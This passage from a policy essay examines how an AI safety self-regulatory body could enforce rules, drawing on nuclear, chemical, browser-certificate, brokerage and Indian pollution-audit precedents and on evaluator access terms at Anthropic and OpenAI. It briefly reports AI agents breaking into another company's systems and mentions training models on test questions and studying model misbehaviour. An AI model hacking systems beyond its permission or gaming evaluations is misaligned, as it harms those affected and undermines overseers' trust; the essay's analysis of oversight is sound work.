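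King and Lenox suggest that the code helped careless companies hide their poor practices. Every member could display the same badge, so outsiders found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, and the careless ones had more to gain from joining. A developer with weak safeguards would have the same reason to join an AI body that could not punish it.

By 2002 the industry had tightened the programme, replacing the original codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and need impartial checks on compliance.

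### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspect each plant and write a confidential report. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considers INPO a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the operators.

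INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant, but it puts pressure on the people in charge. A vice-president at one operator told Claims Journal (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010) that chief executives have to explain their results and plans to their peers. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, INPO can go to a company's board if a plant does not improve, and its pressure has led to changes of leadership. A plant's rating also affects the cost of its insurance. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but it had more authority after a review by senior executives.

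A government regulator backed this pressure. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after its own inspection. The NRC also closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO told the company's directors that senior managers were to blame, and the chief executive and the president left the following year.

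Safety improved. By the industry's count, a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, so the improvement cannot all be credited to INPO. Both organizations missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining.

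Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few and share a reputation. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas in INPO's early years most nuclear operators sold electricity at regulated prices in separate territories, so they lost little by helping one another. SAFA also has no AI regulator to which it could send a damning report, and few insurers know enough about frontier models to price the risk.

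### Browser makers that act alone

On the web, browser makers act as powerful customers and punish the companies that issue digital certificates. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate showing that the site belongs to the bank. Private companies issue these certificates, and each browser maker keeps a list of the issuers it trusts. Issuers and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body founded in 2005.

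Under the Forum's bylaws, a new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers. In 2019 the members voted on shortening the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months, so that stolen or faulty certificates would expire sooner. All seven browser makers that voted were in favour, but the proposal failed because the issuers voted 20 to 11 against it, with two abstaining.

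Five months later Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates with a longer life. Issuers had to comply or lose access to every iPhone user. In 2025 the Forum voted to cut the maximum to 47 days by 2029. This time no issuer voted against the cut, though five abstained. Issuers may have concluded that a veto was of little use when a browser maker could impose the rule alone.

The Forum does not punish issuers that break its rules. Each browser maker decides whether to stop trusting them. In 2017 Google's Chrome team accused Symantec, one of the largest issuers, of failing to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called the figure exaggerated and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Chrome withdrew its trust in stages, finishing in October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor. In June 2024 Google announced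 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, after years of rule violations and slow corrections. Entrust sold its public web certificate business to a competitor early the next year.

These sanctions were severe, and no group of issuers could vote them down. Google also limited the harm to websites by letting Chrome accept Entrust's older certificates until they expired, which gave the sites time to find a new supplier. But neither company could appeal to a neutral body, and Google runs its own certificate issuer, which competes with the ones it judges.

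In AI, cloud providers are best placed to act like browser makers, because many businesses buy models through them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each refuse to host a model that had failed a safety review. They would have to decide separately, since a joint boycott could break antitrust law. All three also have conflicts of interest, because they develop models and own shares in other developers. Governments, banks and hospitals have fewer conflicts, and they could require a review body's approval in their contracts.

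### FINRA's fines and bars

FINRA has much stronger formal powers than the other three bodies. Thomas lists fines, payments to customers, suspensions and permanent bars, which stop a firm from operating as a broker. A firm that contests a charge gets a hearing and can then appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

In June 2021, FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to that time on the trading app Robinhood, which agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year. The penalty came 15 months after some of the violations, which included failures that locked customers out of their accounts in March 2020. That may be fast enough to punish a brokerage firm, but an AI developer might have replaced the offending model by then.

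An appeal to the SEC delays a FINRA fine or suspension, but a bar or expulsion normally takes effect at once. This protects investors from a dishonest broker during the appeal. It also means the sanctions hardest to reverse apply before any government official has reviewed them, and a firm that wins its appeal may already have closed.

Thomas mentions the criticism that FINRA has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. An AI body could avoid this by paying fines into a fund for injured customers. Thomas also suggests protecting people under investigation from self-incrimination, which FINRA's rules do not do. In AI cases, this protection should cover only individual employees, because a company that could withhold its test results would be very hard to investigate.

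### What a supervising agency adds

Thomas's July design would give a supervising agency several powers, each of which deals with a different kind of inaction. The agency would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals, enforce the rules itself when necessary, and examine and punish the SRO.

Thomas argues that the best strategy for an SRO left to itself would be to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. Existing agencies can only partly prevent this. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the power grid's SRO to propose a standard on a particular problem, but it cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the SROs it supervises. Thomas would combine the two powers, so that the agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline set in law and write its own if the SRO failed to produce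 a good one. Developers would usually prefer to draft the rule themselves.

The agency also needs a way to punish an SRO that does not enforce its rules. After the odd-eighths affair, the SEC censured the NASD in 1996 and required it to spend an extra $100 million over five years supervising the market. The SEC could in theory close an SRO by revoking its registration, but nobody would be ready to take over the work, so smaller penalties are a more credible threat. An agency could also dismiss an SRO's executives or send in an outside monitor.

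Thomas would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, and keep it in the Commerce Department. The SEC has far more experience with SROs but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He acknowledges that the Commerce Department traditionally promotes industry's interests.

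### How the threat of government enforcement works

A government agency may make a self-regulatory organization (SRO) stricter without bringing any cases. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an SRO that serves its members, brokers who handle investments for customers. Only the broker can see how an investment turned out. The SRO chooses how often to investigate brokers who report bad results.

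A simplified example shows why the members would want few investigations. An investment returns $200 if it goes well and $20 if it goes badly. A dishonest broker can report the bad result and keep $180. If nobody investigates, the customer has to promise the broker $180 for reporting success, which leaves the customer with $20 either way. If the SRO investigates half of all bad reports, and a broker who lied loses everything, a reward of $90 is enough to keep the broker honest. Frequent investigations save customers money and reduce brokers' income. The SRO therefore investigates rarely, but often enough that not too many customers leave.

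The government also cares about customers, but its investigations cost more because it knows less about the business. It sees how often the SRO investigates and then decides whether to add its own investigations. *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) turns the model into a game with the following payoffs.

| Bad reports the SRO investigates | Members' earnings with no government | The government's best reply | Members' earnings after that reply |
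|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Investigate 67% | 8 |
| 32% | 17 | Investigate another 32% | 10 |
| 67% | 11 | Do nothing | 11 |

With no government, the SRO would investigate 32% of bad reports, because its members earn most that way. Once the government can respond, the SRO does better by investigating 67%, which is just enough to leave the government no reason to act. Customers' gains then rise from 7 to 13.

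Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play this game and three variations of it for ten rounds, half as SROs and half as governments. By the last few rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs reached the outcome the theory predicts, compared with 11% if they had chosen at random. Those playing the government nearly always found the best reply, while those playing the SRO had to think a step ahead and made more mistakes. Because the players could read every payoff from a table, the experiment shows that many people can work out the logic, but it is weaker evidence about how real SROs behave.

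The NASD's history fits the model fairly well, since it brought far more cases against large firms once it knew the SEC was concerned. Before that, the SEC had the same powers but did not know how little the NASD was doing. A threat works only if the agency can see how often the SRO investigates and wants more enforcement itself.

An AI body with no agency behind it might be even more lenient than the SRO in the model. An earlier version of the paper, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), found that an SRO becomes stricter as customers' alternatives improve, because dissatisfied customers can leave. Most people who might die in an epidemic caused by misuse of an AI model are not the developer's customers, so they have no business to take elsewhere.

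### Thomas's division of the work

In April, Thomas proposed letting the SRO suspend models and impose fines with the force of federal law. The supervising agency could sue if the SRO failed to act. By July, he proposed giving most of the heavy sanctions to the agency instead. The SRO's staff would audit companies throughout a model's life and settle most disputes by agreeing on fixes. The SRO could also order extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The agency would focus on major violations that called for a large fine or the suspension of a model already in use.

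This division is practical because the SRO would have more staff and better-paid engineers, and the agency could save its smaller budget for the most important cases. But if DeMarzo and colleagues are right, the SRO can be lenient about minor violations when the agency never looks at them, because it has no reason to fear that the agency will step in. Minor violations, such as a late incident report, are often the first sign of a bigger problem. To counter this, the agency could reopen a random sample of the SRO's closed cases each year and publish how many it would have decided differently.

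The July plan may also be slow in an emergency. If a model starts helping people attack hospital computers on a Friday night, the SRO's staff will probably know first, but only the agency could take the model off the market. A better arrangement would let the SRO order a provisional suspension of up to 14 days and require an agency official to confirm or cancel it within 48 hours. The agency would then decide on any longer suspension.

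### SAFA without a supervising agency

Even without a supervising agency, SAFA could use the sanctions on the lower half of the ladder. For example, it could withdraw accreditation from auditors that approve bad work, publish the names of members that break their promises, and collect fines that members have agreed by contract to pay.

The three founders would have to impose these penalties on one another, and no government would step in if they did not. In its first years SAFA would therefore resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

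The three companies face some threat of government action, since the White House implied that it might go further if they failed to agree on standards. But the White House has not pushed hard for new rules since its draft executive order stalled, so the companies may not take this threat very seriously.

A more definite threat comes from Australia, whose government announced on 10 November that it would legislate safety rules for every frontier AI company operating there, with a new regulator and "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft law or a starting date. Australia is a small market for American developers, but several countries with similar laws could have the effect that DeMarzo and colleagues describe, especially if they promised lighter inspections to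 companies that SAFA had examined properly.

SAFA also could not punish a company that never joined. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. If Meta stayed out, every sanction on a member would give it a small advantage, which members could cite as a reason for leniency. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the federal government could buy AI only from companies that follow approved standards. This would apply to Meta too if it wanted government contracts.

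### Political control of the agency

Giving the government a larger role also creates risks. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the supervising agency's attitude will follow that of the party in power. A president could have the agency reject a disfavoured developer's appeals or pick its models for suspension. The president could also have the agency ignore violations by a favoured developer, and the SRO would then have nothing to fear from being lenient.

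Thomas would protect the SRO from too much interference by letting the agency change rules only on subjects listed in the law. The agency would also have to give reasons, invite public comment when it requested a rule, and defend its decisions in court if challenged. These limits do less to correct an agency that fails to act. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), federal courts have usually refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress could reduce the risk of inaction by requiring the agency to take some steps, such as deciding on every suspension within 30 days.

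Political control also has an advantage, because voters can remove a president whose agency let a dangerous model through but cannot remove the directors of a private SRO. Existing SROs give industry a great deal of power, which *Double Deference in Administrative Law* describes as intentional. If the agency defers to the SRO and a court defers to the agency, a developer or a member of the public may never get an independent review of a bad decision.

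### Limits on delegating power to private bodies

The private nondelegation doctrine, a rule of US constitutional law, prevents Congress from giving government power to a private body unless a government agency keeps control. Thomas therefore requires the agency to approve every new SRO rule. Some courts have suggested that the agency must also be able to edit the rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind the SRO for horse racing, partly because the Federal Trade Commission could only accept or reject the SRO's proposals. Congress changed the law within weeks.

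The doctrine affects sanctions too. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA tried to expel a brokerage firm through a fast procedure, which would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. An appeals court held that this was probably unconstitutional and barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had passed.

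An AI body with legal powers would face the same objection if it could ban a developer from the market by itself. A short suspension that an agency official must confirm within 48 hours would be easier to defend, though a court might still require the official to approve it first. SAFA would largely avoid the problem because its powers would come from contracts with its members, but those contracts could not bind anyone else.

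### Several private regulators at once

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a government commission license several private regulators, rather than rely on a single SRO. A developer could choose one of them or none. Each regulator would set its own standards and audit its clients once a year. A developer that passed would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

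Competition could lead regulators to find cheaper and better ways of testing models, and it would stop one group of developers from controlling all the rules. But developers might look for the most lenient regulator. Ball deals with this through collective punishment. If a regulator ignored a client's violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection. Careful developers would have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients.

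Whether this works depends on the chance of losing the licence. If a lenient regulator saves a developer $20 million a year and legal protection is worth $300 million, a 5% yearly chance of losing that protection costs the developer $15 million a year on average, so it would choose the lenient regulator. At 10%, the average cost rises to $30 million, and the stricter regulator becomes the better choice.

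The commission may find it hard to make its threat to revoke a regulator's licence believable. If one regulator had certified most of the large developers, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong, so officials would be tempted to overlook the violation. Revoking the licence of a regulator with only two clients would be easier, but Thomas points out that such a small group exerts little peer pressure. He would require each regulator to have a minimum number of members, which in his view would make it close to an SRO.

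Legal protection is also a weak incentive where the danger is greatest. A company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for all the damage, as Thomas notes, so it may give little thought to lawsuits of that size. Several private regulators would therefore still need to share a minimum set of tests for the worst risks.

Other rules could make it harder for developers to seek out a lenient regulator. A developer under investigation should not be able to change regulators until the case is over. The commission could also assign developers to regulators at random, so that no regulator would win clients by being lenient. Regulators could still compete if the commission gave more work to those whose audits found the most serious problems and were confirmed by a second inspection.

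## Who gathers the evidence, who pays and who may publish

A board's decision can be no better than its evidence. In the earlier example, seven unbiased, independent members punished about a quarter of innocent companies because the file they read was misleading in one case out of four. A developer that can slant the file in its own favour can therefore influence the decision without having a vote.

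### Where a developer can influence the evidence

Suppose an outside evaluator checks a safety claim, such as the earlier one about untrained testers growing a dangerous virus, and reports to the review body. The developer can affect the result at every stage.

| Stage | What the developer can do | A rule that would limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Hire a lenient one, or drop a strict one | The review body assigns evaluators |
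| Access | Withhold a version of the model, a record or a member of staff | An unexplained refusal counts against the claim |
| Testing | Set a short deadline, or train the model on the test questions | The evaluator sets the timetable and runs the tests where the developer cannot watch |
| Draft report | Press for milder conclusions while correcting facts | The evaluator publishes the company's comments and its own replies |
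| Redactions | Remove the evidence behind an unwelcome finding | An outside arbitrator settles disputes |
| Delivery to the board | Send a summary in place of the report | The evaluator sends the full report to every voting member |

A developer can weaken an investigation by allowing too little time, even if it hides nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. They had a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

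The drafting stage is easier to open to outsiders. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI automating research and development. When Anthropic planned changes to its report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix listing the differences, so readers could check whether METR had dropped any criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists the private evidence behind its conclusions, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

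### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing their own auditors comes from pollution control in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required a yearly audit from the plants most likely to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke.

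Seemingly strict rules barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and people at the plants told researchers that as little as 10,000 rupees could buy a report. At such prices, some auditors probably took no measurements.

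Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 633 plants that looked eligible for audits to the new system or the old one, then removed ineligible plants from both groups by the same criteria, leaving 473 plants, most of them textile factories. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that 233 of these were under the new system and 240 under the old one.

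Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

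Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at plants under the old system too, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke particle readings just below the limit in back-checks | 19% | 14% |

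Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for smoke particles. The back-checks found that 59% did.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they were randomly assigned and centrally paid. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with more honest ones. A cluster of readings just below the limit shows that some false reporting continued.

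About six months after the last audits, the researchers also measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Capping a few extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

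The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because honest audits changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear a penalty, and the regulator seldom penalised small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

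Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The trial lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually have colluded with auditors.

### What carries over to AI

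AI evaluators face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors, because an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may lose its next contract or its access to the next model. Since the same Gujarat firms reported differently under different terms, a review body should focus more on evaluators' contracts than on finding people of good character.

Back-checks need some adjustment for AI models, because a safety case may depend on a single test. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified one reading had a 20% chance of having it repeated, while one who falsified five had a 67% chance of having at least one repeated. The review body should therefore always repeat the tests that matter most and pick only the others at random.

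An AI evaluator's mistakes are also much harder to identify. Gujarat's back-checkers used the same instruments as the auditors, and the limit for smoke particles was a number. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the settings tested. Two careful, honest evaluators can therefore disagree. A bonus for matching the back-check might encourage them to use the same methods, and they would then miss the same problems. The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests, so it would have to keep a copy of the version the first evaluator tested.

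Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier models, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. These groups specialise, so a lottery could send a biology case to experts on deception. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where such learning takes time. A review body could choose at random among the two or three groups qualified for a case and keep that group for two years.

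Repeating tests puts secrecy at risk, because each test gives more people access to an unreleased model. A government laboratory would be a sensible choice to recheck results, since its staff can hold security clearances. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, more than any of the nonprofits.

### Independence when the developer pays

Most outside evaluators of AI now work under private contracts with developers. Brundage and colleagues set out what independence would require if this continued. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company under review, and the rest of the team should disclose any they hold. The fee should not depend on the findings. Auditors should keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and people should wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor.

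The paper allows some exceptions because experts are scarce. For instance, someone who had recently left a developer could answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor but could not lead the audit. Several of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, so they know the difficulties well but also have an interest in a larger market for audits.

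The criterion limiting the share of an evaluator's fees that comes from any one client is hard to meet with so few developers. In other professions, an auditor's independence comes into doubt when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator with six frontier developers as equal clients would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and an evaluator could also take on other kinds of work to help it stay below the limit.

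Evaluators that take no money from developers still need the developers' permission to access the next model. A charity can fund the evaluators instead, but only a law or a binding membership agreement can guarantee them access.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit. The first is the best current practice. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the developer's word, and at the fourth they could rule out serious deception by the developer. The top two levels are not yet feasible. A board should know an audit's level before it votes, because "no problem found" means much less when the auditor saw only what the developer chose to show.

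### Licensed verifiers

Several bills would have the state license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers against safety goals the government sets. Ball's plan for competing private regulators takes a similar approach, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, describes the bills' progress.

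The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest frontier developers to retain a licensed IVO, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed in this year's session, would have been voluntary. It would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without protecting it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

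The essay's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO under these schemes. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that licensing does not solve this problem. Auditors there needed a certificate, could lose it for lying and sent their reports to the regulator, yet 29% of their readings were false in the plants' favour. Lawmakers could keep the licences but have the licensing agency assign each developer an IVO and repeat some of the IVO's tests.

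### Letting insurers choose the evaluators

The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have to pay for the damage if it underestimated a model's danger, so it would have a financial reason to assess the risk carefully and to want an evaluator who found problems before it set the premium. Brundage and colleagues also see insurers as natural employers for auditors, though they do not recommend any one way of paying.

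Relying on insurers to pay for safety tests works best for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from a model that gives bad financial advice or leaks customers' data. Insurers can learn from past claims, and a careless insurer soon loses money. But frontier AI could also cause rare disasters far larger than any policy would cover. A $5 million test that lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save society $100 million a year on average. An insurer whose policy paid out at most $1 billion would save only $1 million a year on average, so it would not buy the test.

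Insurance also depends on courts holding developers responsible. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, favour lower premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments, but warn that the plan would need strong liability laws. They also warn that AI risks may be global and affect many systems at once, unlike the local risks covered by car insurance.

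An insurer has little reason to publish what it learns, since a rival could use the findings to set its own prices. A government that required insurance would therefore need separate disclosure rules. It would also need to set minimum tests for disasters whose losses would exceed the policy limit.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has published its terms in some detail.

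| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
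| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say publicly whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

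Anthropic cannot veto the outside evaluator METR's reports on risks, incidents and company practices, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the risk of chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

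Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its examiners and cannot end their stay, Anthropic chose METR and could decline to renew the agreement.

OpenAI's terms give it more control over the evidence. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the company can also ask assessors to delay publication.

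The other three agreements are narrower still. METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the question a review body would most often have to decide.

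In September, Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they could see what employees tell one another. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

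A review body could make the better terms a condition of membership. Every developer would then have to give evaluators the same access, and none could give a friendly evaluator more than a critical one.

### Fees, pooled funds and levies

Paying evaluators from a central fund instead of having developers pay them helps only if developers also stop choosing the evaluators. Otherwise, the evaluators would still have a reason to please the developers.

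| Source of money | Who would choose the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | The developer | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Pooled fund | The fund | A large contributor can threaten to leave |
| Insurer | The insurer | It has little reason to prevent losses above the policy limit |
| Levy on compute providers | The review body or an agency | It needs a law |

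Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would select and pay assessors. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding.

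A voluntary fund of this kind could start quickly, but developers could stop paying. If one company supplied $50 million of a $150 million fund, its departure would cut the budget by a third, which might discourage the fund's managers from assigning it a strict assessor. Developers could reduce this risk by paying three years in advance and forfeiting the money if they left.

Thomas would put a levy on the companies that supply computing power for AI. If the law fixed the rate, nobody could withhold payment after an unwelcome report. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably pay much of the levy. All three also develop models, but paying would give them no say in choosing evaluators. The levy would have to cover the computing power a company uses itself as well as what it sells, or a developer with its own data centres would pay nothing.

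Whoever pays, the fee must cover a proper investigation. The fee under Gujarat's new system was nearly twice the old average, and the back-checks cost extra.

### Publishing findings whatever the board decides

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator achieves little if the board can suppress the report. The rules should therefore separate the right to publish from the power to impose penalties. When the staff or an evaluator finished a report, the full text would go to every voting member and to the supervising agency on the same day. A public version would follow within 30 days. The board could add its reasons for disagreeing, but no vote could stop or delay publication.

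Such a rule might have exposed the odd-eighths affair two years earlier. If the 1992 memo had gone automatically to the SEC as well as to the NASD's managers, the market makers' control of the NASD's committees would have mattered much less. Under the same rule, AI developers with enough votes to block a fine could not keep the evidence from customers, insurers and the government.

SAFA has no supervising agency, so its staff would need another recipient outside the founders' control. The Commerce Department's testing office would be an obvious choice.

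Publishing findings early could hurt a company that has done nothing wrong, so the company should have perhaps ten working days before publication to correct factual errors. Its reply should appear alongside the findings. If the company disputes a conclusion, the evaluator could answer in the same document.

### Protection for people who speak to evaluators

Employees usually know things that are not in the documents. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

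Whichever account is right, employees who cannot tell which conversations are allowed will probably avoid them all. A review body could publish a list of what staff may tell an accredited evaluator without permission, including past incidents, failed tests and pressure to change a result. Managers should not be present at interviews. Before dismissing anyone who had spoken to an evaluator in the previous year, a developer would have to show an independent official that the dismissal had another cause.

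Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar channels for developers' employees, and rewards for whistleblowers. The review body's own staff need the same protection, because they would be the first to know if the board tried to suppress a finding. An unconfirmed statement should be investigated further before anyone publishes it as fact, but the company should not be the only one able to confirm it.

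### Objections from secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. A report explaining how to get around a model's biology safeguards would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. Details of training and computing power are commercially valuable, and evaluators may work for several competitors. Anthropic generally withholds its model architecture from METR because of this possible overlap, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team inside Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

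Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because a developer could train its next model to answer them. Companies may be more candid when they know outsiders will not read the report, and INPO's confidential inspections of nuclear plants are an encouraging precedent.

These objections justify delaying or removing certain details, but not withholding the whole report from everyone outside the company. INPO could send a damning assessment to the nuclear regulator. An AI review body could likewise give the agency the full text and publish only the claim, the evaluator's conclusion, the level of assurance and the limits on access. It might publicly disclose that a safeguard failed in 12 of 100 attempts without describing them.

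Sending everything to an agency gives spies another target, and officials could leak a report or use it against a company that has fallen out of favour. The most dangerous material could stay on the developer's premises, where cleared officials would read it without taking copies.

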